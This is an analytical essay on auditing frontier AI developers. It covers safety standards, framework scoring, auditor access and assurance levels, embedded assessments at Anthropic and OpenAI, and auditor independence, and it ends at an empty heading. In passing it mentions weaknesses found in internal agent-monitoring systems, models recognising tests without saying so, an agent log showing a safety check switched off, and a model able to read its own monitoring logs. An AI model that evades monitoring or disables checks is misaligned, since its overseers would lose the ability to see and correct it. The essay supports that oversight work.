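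An auditor can't judge good practice only by how many companies follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that none had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the Index examined. These trials measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to cause harm, for example by comparing people who have the system with people who don't. If only common practices counted, an auditor couldn't criticise any of the nine companies for not running one. The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, so a standard based only on common practice would have become weaker too.

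An American court faced a similar problem in *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather reports because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners of these two liable anyway, since a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An auditor can likewise fault a developer for not running uplift trials, even if few developers run them, provided there is evidence that the trials work.

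For most practices in frontier AI, that evidence is thin. An uplift trial at least measures what people are worried about. It is much harder to show that a board committee or a longer safety framework prevents harm. When the scoring study discusses the benefits of improving frameworks, it simply assumes that better ones go with lower risk.

A usable standard must also be precise enough for a company to fail it. A requirement to "test thoroughly" is too vague. A precise standard could require the company to give two experienced attackers 40 hours with the version that customers will receive, though 40 hours may be too few next year.

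### The available standards

The Frontier Model Forum describes its report on outside assessments as an account of current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", and leaves auditing and legal compliance out of its scope. An auditor can still use the report to ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles, and whether the test includes planning over several steps and users with different levels of skill. The auditor can also ask whether the test is so easy that it gives no warning, or so hard that it misses a danger already within reach. But the report can't be used to pass or fail a company overall, because it recommends most practices only where appropriate.

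The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and applies to any organisation that uses or builds AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An auditor can use these to find gaps, such as a risk that the company identified during mapping but never measured. NIST set no pass mark and no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so two auditors with the same findings could disagree about whether a company did enough.

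ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, including its policies, division of responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A certification body inspects the system and issues a certificate if it meets the requirements. The certificate shows that the company has a procedure for managing risk and correcting its mistakes, but it doesn't show that any model is safe. A company could assess its models' biological risks every quarter and document each assessment perfectly, but use a poor test every time. Certificates also have a stated scope, so an auditor should check that it includes the team that builds the frontier models and not just, say, the customer-service product.

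The EU's code of practice most closely matches what a frontier audit covers, and auditors can use it as a benchmark even for a company that hasn't signed it. For instance, they can check whether qualified outsiders evaluated the model and how early the company began looking for them. If a company that hasn't signed had no outside evaluation and didn't start looking for evaluators early, the auditor can report that it fell short of the code but not that it broke a commitment.

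Testers publish their own standards, such as Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluations. These tend to be closest to current technology, because testers spend their time attacking and measuring new models. They are also partly commercial, so an auditor should look for agreement from a tester who doesn't sell the service in question.

No single document covers a whole audit. An auditor could reasonably use ISO/IEC 42001 to check whether a company has a release procedure, the European code to check whether outsiders took part, and a tester's standard to judge whether the test was hard enough.

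### Scoring frameworks against older industries

Another approach is to take standards from industries that have managed serious dangers for decades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It builds on ratings first published in 2024 by SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process. One criterion is whether the framework defines the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. Scores range from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it handles the subject to the highest possible standard, with fixed steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. Tentative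 wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups, and a second did it for governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This makes the final scores more consistent, but readers can't tell from them how much two people scoring alone would have disagreed.

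Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less, and the median was 18%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

The researchers scored only the text of each framework, against a deliberately aspirational benchmark. They didn't count system cards, research papers or anything the company does in private. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't mean that it does a third of what it should, or that its models are 34% safe. This method would underrate a careful company with a short framework and could overrate a careless one with a well-written framework. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold that was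 far too high.

The most useful figure for an auditor may be the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing provision for every criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. In governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so companies have already written down good arrangements that most of their competitors haven't adopted. An auditor can fairly ask why a developer has no senior risk officer when another developer has one. In risk analysis and evaluation, the imaginary company would score only 39%. Good methods may not exist yet in this area, so it would be harsher to blame one company for lacking them.

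Copying the best provision has a drawback, though. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the study's five frontier companies. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a great deal, because it won't have to keep its promises soon.

SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped to write the framework of one of those companies, G42. G42 came third overall with 24% and received the highest mark of all, 90%, for its commitment to external audits. The study discloses SaferAI's role and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the framework's text justifies that mark.

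The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### How the AI Safety Index differs

The latest AI Safety Index also came out in July 2026. It covers more than frameworks, including test results, reported harms, whistleblowing and lobbying.

| | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute |
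|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 9 |
| Criteria | 65, with fixed weights | 37 indicators, which each reviewer could weigh differently |
| Evidence | Published safety frameworks | Public information up to 3 June 2026, and survey answers from five companies |
| Graders | Four researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Highest overall result | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, 2.66 on a scale that ends at 4.3 |
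| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 |

Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the study and much lower in the Index. Both results can be right, but either ranking alone gives a poor idea of how the companies differ. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index also counted research, testing and conduct, where Google DeepMind did better.

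In the Index's category for safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades are more recent than the study's scores but don't independently confirm them, because the institute took its indicators for this category from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence. The institute's own reviewers decided the grades.

The reviewers could not see inside the companies. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", but an auditor is supposed to test that assumption. If a company wrongly reported that it had tested its final model, its grade could rise. Secrecy can lower a grade, because graders can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. The Index also leaves out some things that companies rarely publish, such as how much they spend on protecting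 model weights.

Some of the indicators are also doubtful standards of good practice. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could oppose such a ban and still run excellent safety tests. An auditor can borrow many of the Index's questions about testing and governance, but should leave out those that measure agreement with the institute's politics.

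The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the institute's approach doesn't suit the way it develops models (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral releases open models that customers can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some criteria, since a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model running on someone else's computer. But Mistral also hadn't published the safety framework it promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which it could have done while still releasing open models.

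### Disputes about who sets the standard, and when

Companies have written many of the norms by which auditors might judge them. They know the technology best, and a standard written without them could demand tests that nobody can run. But they also know which requirements would be expensive, and may leave those out. An auditor can partly address this by treating industry documents as a minimum. A developer that falls below what its own trade body describes as current practice has little reason to call that minimum unrealistic. Meeting the minimum shouldn't be enough for a clean report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of accepting those the company has chosen.

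Standards also become outdated quickly. International bodies usually take years to revise a standard, while a developer may release several models in one year. Testing answers to single questions might have been sensible for a chatbot, but it would miss most of what can go wrong with an agent that works unsupervised for hours. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could lag behind the industry or turn into a checkbox exercise. One remedy is to combine a lasting aim with a specific minimum that the auditor reviews regularly. For example, a standard could require testers to be at least as capable as the attackers the company expects and to spend at least 40 hours attacking the system, with the auditor reviewing the number of hours every six months.

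Companies' strongest objection to frequent revision of good practice is that auditors may invent criteria after the fact, which companies can't prepare for. No set of tests is complete, so an auditor who has seen the results can always name another test that a responsible developer would have run, and after an accident that test will seem obvious.

The fairest approach is for the auditor and the company to agree on the criteria in writing before the auditor sees any evidence. The agreement should specify each standard, its version, and what would count as failing it. It shouldn't give the company a veto, because the company would use it to remove the criteria it expected to fail. If they can't agree on a criterion, the auditor can keep it and print the company's objection beside it.

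When auditors announce their criteria in advance, companies can prepare for the test instead of the danger. Schools solve this problem by publishing the syllabus but keeping the exam questions secret. Similarly, an auditor can announce that experts will attack the safeguards for 40 hours without saying which attacks they will try.

Companies also need room to depart from a standard when they have a better idea. Listed companies in Britain have long had this room under a rule called "comply or explain", which lets them ignore a provision of the corporate governance code if they tell shareholders why. The same rule would suit frontier AI, where a new method may well be better than the standard one. The danger is that companies will give bland explanations, such as "We considered this test disproportionate". They should therefore state what they did instead, give evidence that it works at least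 as well and name the person who approved it.

Auditors will still find problems that nobody anticipated. If the agreed criteria cover only attacks by customers, and the auditor discovers that the model can read its own monitoring logs, the auditor should report this as a separate observation, not as a failure to meet a standard, and add the subject to the criteria for the next audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. The company should be able to dispute what the auditor saw, but not to remove the observation because it was unexpected.

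### When the criteria disagree

A company's policy, the law and good practice sometimes conflict. For example, if a policy requires a test from 2024 and staff replace it with a much harder one, they have broken the policy by improving on it. The auditor should record the breach, because a policy isn't worth much if staff can override it whenever they think they know better. The auditor should also recommend that the company update the policy. Following good practice doesn't excuse breaking the law or a promise, but it can show that the breach did no harm.

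Policies that judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models are more worrying. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. The second version had no such provision. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If several companies had rules of this kind, each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the last one on the market, and all could pass a compliance review. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors are less careful. That may be a good reason for a company to want a flexible policy, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. An auditor should report both that the policy permitted the release and what an absolute standard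 would have required.

### A true statement that rests on a weak test

The hypothetical company's statement about biological misuse can pass three checks and fail the fourth. Suppose the company's policy requires staff to test a model on at least 1,000 harmful requests before release and then get the safety committee's approval. Staff test the final model on 1,000 requests, and it refuses 992, or 99.2%. The committee sees the results and approves the release. Elsewhere in the system card, the company explains that the requests were direct, single questions and that no outsiders took part in the test.

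The statement is true, at least as a description of the test, and the company has followed its policy. SB 53 doesn't say how hard a safeguard test must be, so an auditor would probably find no breach of the law. In Europe, though, the test might well not meet the AI Act's requirement for state-of-the-art methods.

The test was weak because nobody tried to get around a refusal. Before the audit began, the auditor adopted a criterion from current testing practice that people experienced in attacking AI systems must spend at least 40 hours trying to defeat the safeguards. The company didn't do this, and its only explanation is that the launch date was close. The auditor therefore hires such people. They hold 200 conversations in which they rephrase, split up or disguise each request, and they get useful help in 60 of them.

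| Question | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | Supported, for the test the company ran | Test log, model version, committee minutes |
| Did the company follow its policy? | Yes | Policy in force on the release date |
| Did it comply with SB 53? | No breach found | Published framework and report on the model |
| Did the test meet good practice? | No, and the explanation was inadequate | Criterion agreed before the audit, and 60 successes in 200 attempts |

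The auditor shouldn't combine these findings into one grade. Three passes out of four might look like 75%, although for anyone worried about biological weapons the single failure matters more than the three passes. Nor should the auditor suggest that the company lied. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports, with the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and the level of confidence. Within that structure, the summary on the first page could read:

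> "The company reported its test accurately and followed its own policy, and we found no breach of SB 53. However, the test contained only direct questions, so it does not show that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Our testers got past them in 60 of 200 attempts."

The full report should then name the standard the company failed to meet and give its date, its author and any objection the company made to it. Readers who think 40 hours of attack is too much to require can disregard the failure but will still know about the 60 conversations.

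The company may prefer to announce only that an independent auditor has confirmed its 99% figure, which would be true but misleading. The auditor can guard against this by including a term in the contract, before work starts, that requires the company to quote all of the findings if it quotes any of them in public.

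## What auditors need to see and how sure they can be

The testers who got past the hypothetical company's safeguards in 60 of 200 attempts needed only the version of the model that customers use. The auditor needed the company's internal minutes to confirm that the safety committee had approved the release. Without them, the auditor could only have repeated what the company said.

### What each kind of access can show

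| What the auditor can use | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the product answered the testers on the days of the test | How the company uses stronger models internally |
| Unreleased models | What a model can do before customers get it, or with its refusals removed | Whether the company later releases or uses the same version |
| Model internals | Whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it | What the company does with that knowledge |
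| Training records | Which behaviour the training rewarded | How the finished model behaves in new situations |
| Activity logs | What the company's AI agents did where something recorded them | What they did elsewhere |
| Governance documents | Who approved a decision, when, and on what evidence | Whether staff work the way the documents describe |
| Staff | How things work in practice, and which records to ask for | Whether people remember correctly and feel free to talk |

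Reviewers can do useful work with only published documents. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) examines how Anthropic judged one model's chemical and biological (CB) risks. The reviewers found that the judgement relied largely on subjective evidence, and that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any outside assessment of the non-public information behind it. They could criticise the reasoning but not check the evidence, so they asked for a third party to see all the data and put follow-up questions to the company.

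Developers have let outsiders test unreleased models for several years. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, long autonomous tasks and the planning of laboratory work. Charnock and colleagues note that some testers also receive a version without the usual refusals, so they can test its knowledge on questions the customer version would refuse to answer. But a tester using an API can't see which model is answering. If staff connected testers to an older version by mistake, the answers would look normal.

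Researchers with access to a model's internals can study the computations behind an answer. For instance, they can look for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so, a possibility that worries Apollo Research. The methods for interpreting these computations are still immature, so an auditor should look for other evidence to corroborate the findings.

Nobody could read all the training records and activity logs, so auditors have to sample them or use AI models to read them. Either method can miss a rare event. Staff can help by telling auditors where to look.

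Auditors learn more by combining several kinds of access. Suppose a log shows that an agent switched off a safety check. An engineer might explain that the agent's instructions were ambiguous, and the auditor could then give the same model clearer instructions to see whether it switches the check off again. Without the engineer, the auditor might never suspect the instructions, and could not test the engineer's explanation without access to the model.

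Many outside reviews so far have relied on documents and the company's answers to questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, draws partly on evidence from an earlier review. In that earlier review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is far better than reading only the public report, but METR could have missed a wrong answer from the company.

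METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that this access let it reach a conclusion about the level of risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the progress report for its supporters, so it had reason to present its work favorably, but the explanation is plausible. If a company really did share its most capable model, an assessor who has tested that model no longer has to warn that a stronger, undisclosed one may exist.

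### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can publish the same conclusion after seeing very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels range from audits of a particular system over a limited time to continuous verification that could withstand deception. They describe the audit, not the company, so a company might pass at AAL-1 and fail a more thorough audit at AAL-2.

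| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Can the auditor rule out serious deception? | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company supplies | No | Yes, as the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Fewer of the company's statements | No | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
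| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little | Not completely | No |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Nothing that could hide a material deception | Yes | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers, including companies up to a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The two higher levels need research and pilot projects first, because neither the technology nor the organisations are ready.

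Ruling out deception is difficult because the auditor must show that nothing important exists beyond what the company revealed. One approach is to check how the company used its computing power. For example, its data centres might have supplied 100 million chip-hours last quarter, while its records of training, experiments and customer use account for 93 million. The missing 7 million could be due to idle machines and sloppy bookkeeping, or the company could have used them to train a model without telling the auditor. To tell which, the auditor would need measurements that the company couldn't have altered, covering every data centre it used, including any it rented under another name.

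Below AAL-4, readers still have to trust the company not to attempt a determined deception. There is some reason for that trust, because a large deception would require many employees to stay silent, and any of them might go to a journalist or a regulator. But a small omission takes only one or two people. An engineer who exported the logs for only eleven of the company's twelve monitoring systems could mislead an AAL-1 auditor, perhaps by accident, without anyone else knowing.

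### Working inside the company

An auditor who works inside the company is more likely to notice the twelfth system. Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which outsiders get access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. These outsiders usually work in the company's offices, like government inspectors at banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses.

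When assessors work on site, the company can show them sensitive systems on its own machines instead of sending copies elsewhere. Assessors can ask staff in person about anything odd they find, and they are already familiar with the company if an accident happens. Charnock and colleagues also expect assessors to find weaknesses before those weaknesses cause an incident.

Anyone setting up such an assessment has seven choices to make.

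| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | All three at least |
| How do they gather information? | Through infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
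| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them all beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
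| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government if they fail to act |

Under the recommendation on information, assessors should get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. Without such a rule, assessors have to justify a request for a document before knowing what is in it.

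Continuous assessment costs more than a short visit, but it lets assessors check whether a repair worked and still works two months later. It also reduces the need for surprise inspections, because staff can't prepare for a visit when assessors are always there. Where continuous work isn't possible yet, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with follow-up after major events, but only as an interim arrangement.

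Developers reasonably worry that on-site assessors will see and overhear things unrelated to the assessment, and that engineers who help them will have less time for their own work. Proposed remedies include supervising the assessors, keeping them away from unrelated projects and appointing a company liaison. But too much supervision would remove the main benefit of being on site, because an assessor who is supervised in every conversation learns little more than one who sends questions by email.

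### The first assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and published its account on 26 March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about.

Even a short, narrow assessment like this can prove that a system has flaws, but a clean result would have been weak evidence that the whole system was sound.

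In July and August of that year, METR and Redwood Research did two separate pieces of work at OpenAI.

One was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On 28 July, METR published its view of which questions such an investigation should answer and what access it would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, so that they could ask how the training had produced the misbehaviour and whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances.

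The investigators got much less access, since they couldn't query the model involved during their six days at OpenAI. From records alone, they could describe what the agents had done and what reasoning the agents had written down. Records can't show what the same model would have done under other conditions, so that part of METR's list required access the investigators didn't have.

The other was a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and the review ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses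 and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary of it.

OpenAI says it has since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their summary on 22 October. Readers therefore have independent evidence of the problems but not of the repairs, which is a good reason for an audit contract to include a return visit to check repairs.

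### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 give four organisations different jobs. Apollo Research will have six people spend four months examining OpenAI's four claims about subversion. If all six work full-time, that is roughly 500 person-days, compared with about 15 for METR's first exercise at Anthropic.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers will have access to relevant code and datasets, and to the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any reasoning traces that exist. They will also be able to query versions of a model saved during training. This access covers only the agreed claims, and only specified models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will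 find it hard to dispute a claim of technical infeasibility, since only OpenAI's engineers know how hard it would be to retrieve a given file.

METR plans two assessments. The first is a search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR may sample versions of the model from different stages of the run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. The second assessment would cover the monitors themselves, but thezvi quotes OpenAI as having only "preliminarily agreed" to it.

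Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, because Goodfire has no stated claim to check, though it will publish some of what it learns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the fourth job, in which the research lab Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on models in the later stages of training.

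Critics say that none of this is the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx complained to NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, he called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Being fired may have made him harsher on the company, but few people know better what outside investigators need at OpenAI.

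OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi finds it plausible that the programme satisfies them.

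The critics are right about the pledge. OpenAI's announcement offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". A researcher who could see only some of them, for one project and without the company's messaging system, would have less access than an ordinary employee. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin cautiously, although proposals existed by then, including minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September.

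Even so, the assessors can see things at OpenAI that outsiders have rarely seen at any developer. Apollo can learn whether a training run rewarded deception without reading Slack messages, but it might well need them to learn whether any engineers had worried about this and received no answer.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his own pledge in September, and the company announced on 15 October that it had given METR employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would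 with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

This is much closer to Amodei's promise than OpenAI's programme is to Altman's, and the wide scope suits AAL-2 better than AAL-1. There are still limits, but news reports describe them differently. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits, whereas CNA says the first two and "certain" details of the architecture may be redacted. The difference matters because an auditor who has seen a design but can't publish it can still judge whether a claim about it is true.

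The ban on customer data protects people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations, but it may limit audits more than it seems to. To check whether a safety test resembles real use, an auditor has to compare the test with real requests. Under the ban, Anthropic would need to supply anonymised examples or summary figures for that comparison.

METR is the only evaluator with this kind of access, which is the third of three tiers Anthropic is developing. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. If Anthropic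 says that "independent evaluators" examined a model, it helps to know which tier they were in.

On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR published a proposal for how developers should treat outside assessors. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews probably matter most for the evidence, because employees are unlikely to describe a manager's shortcuts when someone from management is present. METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

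### Why conclusions expire

METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked, and the results became public three months later. The findings were accurate for the July version, but the system had changed by then.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models and the software around them, and users change their habits. A simple model gives a sense of the speed. Suppose that changes large enough to affect a finding arrive at random, once every two months on average. The probability that none has happened t months after the audit is then:

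P(no such change) = e^(−t/2)

This comes to 61% after one month, 22% after three and 5% after six. After a change, the auditor's evidence describes a different system, but the finding may still be true, since many changes are improvements.

One remedy is to attach validity conditions, which state what must remain true for a finding to hold. In the test of the hypothetical company's safeguards, the auditor might write that the finding holds as long as the model and its filters stay the same, the company offers it to the same kinds of customer, and nobody has published a more effective attack. The last condition can fail even if the company changes nothing. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once an important assumption fails, so that a company can't keep advertising them.

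Someone has to notice when a condition fails. The contract can require the company to report changes, but the company may overlook one or call it minor. For some conditions, the auditor can keep a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that would change with even a trivial alteration to them. The auditor would also need to check the live system to tell whether the company had begun serving customers from other files.

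Events such as a release or a serious incident should prompt a new review, and the parties need to define these events in advance. If every update counts, auditors will repeat their work too often, but a definition limited to new product names would let a company double a model's abilities under the old name without a review. A sensible definition would depend on what the change does, such as giving agents new permissions or raising a capability score by more than an agreed amount.

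Between reviews, automated checks can track things that change quickly and that a computer can measure, such as how a model responds through its API or whether someone has altered a security setting. Suppose a program sends the hypothetical company's model 299 new harmful requests every week. If the model's true failure rate is only 0.2%, at least one request will get through in about 45% of weeks, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off each time. If the alarm instead requires four or more failures, it will go off falsely in about 0.3% of weeks, but would still go off in 98% of weeks if the failure rate rose to 3%.

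The requests have to keep changing, or the company's engineers could train the model on them, deliberately or not. No program of this kind would detect, for example, that the safety committee had stopped meeting. Governance and safety culture change more slowly, so Brundage and colleagues would examine them in periodic deep assessments.

METR's report on the four companies similarly covers each company as a whole, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone is launching a model. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before customers hear of it, and an audit that waited for the launch would miss those months.

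## Keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit

Assessors who return to a company every few months get to know its systems well, but they also come to need its goodwill. Developers take part voluntarily, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so a harsh report might mean less access to the next model. The assessor will know this even if nobody at the company mentions it.

An auditor can be independent of a company in some respects but not others. Six questions distinguish the ways a company can influence a finding, and outsiders could answer most of them from the audit contract and a public register of interests.

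| Question | How it can bias a finding | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The company picks a lenient firm, or drops one that criticised it | Someone else assigns the auditor for a fixed term |
| Who pays? | The auditor fears losing future fees | A fixed fee from a source the company doesn't control |
| Who sets the scope? | The auditor looks only where the company expects to pass | The auditor can add questions, and publishes any refusals |
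| Who controls the conclusions? | The company negotiates the verdict or delays it | The company can correct facts and reply, but the auditor decides |
| What other business or shares link them? | A bad report would cost the auditor other income | No other services to the same client, and no shares in it for lead auditors |
| Where did staff work before, and where will they go next? | They judge former colleagues, or hope for a job | Cooling-off periods in both directions |

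Few people defend paying an auditor only for a favourable result, but Brundage and colleagues think banning such deals isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if it criticises the client. They don't want any audit firm to depend heavily on one client. Outside AI, the usual limit on fees from a single client is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. An AI auditor whose income came equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each, so it would need other customers or a looser limit.

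A company that controls the scope of its audit can make the other safeguards useless by choosing a question with a favorable answer. If the hypothetical company hires an auditor only to recount the refusals in its own test of 1,000 requests, even an honest auditor under no pressure will confirm the 99% figure.

The auditor can keep the company's comments in the audit record so that factual corrections don't turn into a negotiation over the verdict. Making auditors personally responsible for their findings may also help. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

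Share ownership is a problem in this field because many of the people who understand frontier models were paid partly in shares. If a lead auditor held $2 million of a developer's shares and a critical report lowered the price by 10%, the auditor would lose $200,000. Former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly, and people who own index funds may hold small stakes in several developers without having chosen to. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Shares in a rival also matter, because a harsh report could raise their value.

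The prospect of working for a developer can influence an auditor in either direction. An auditor who hopes to be hired may avoid embarrassing the developer, or may try to impress it by finding flaws that its own staff missed. At least one researcher has left METR for OpenAI. Such moves are unsurprising in a small field, and this one doesn't show that METR's work was biased. But readers of an audit report would want to know whether the auditor was applying for a job at the company when writing it.

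### Enron and the credit rating agencies

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Paying for the audit from an independent fund wouldn't have removed this conflict of interest if Andersen had kept the consulting work, so auditors have to stop selling other services to the companies they audit.

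Credit rating agencies failed for another reason before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, explains that if an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. A ban on consulting wouldn't have helped, because the agencies were competing for the rating work itself, so the choice of agency needed to be taken away from the banks.

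### The Gujarat experiment

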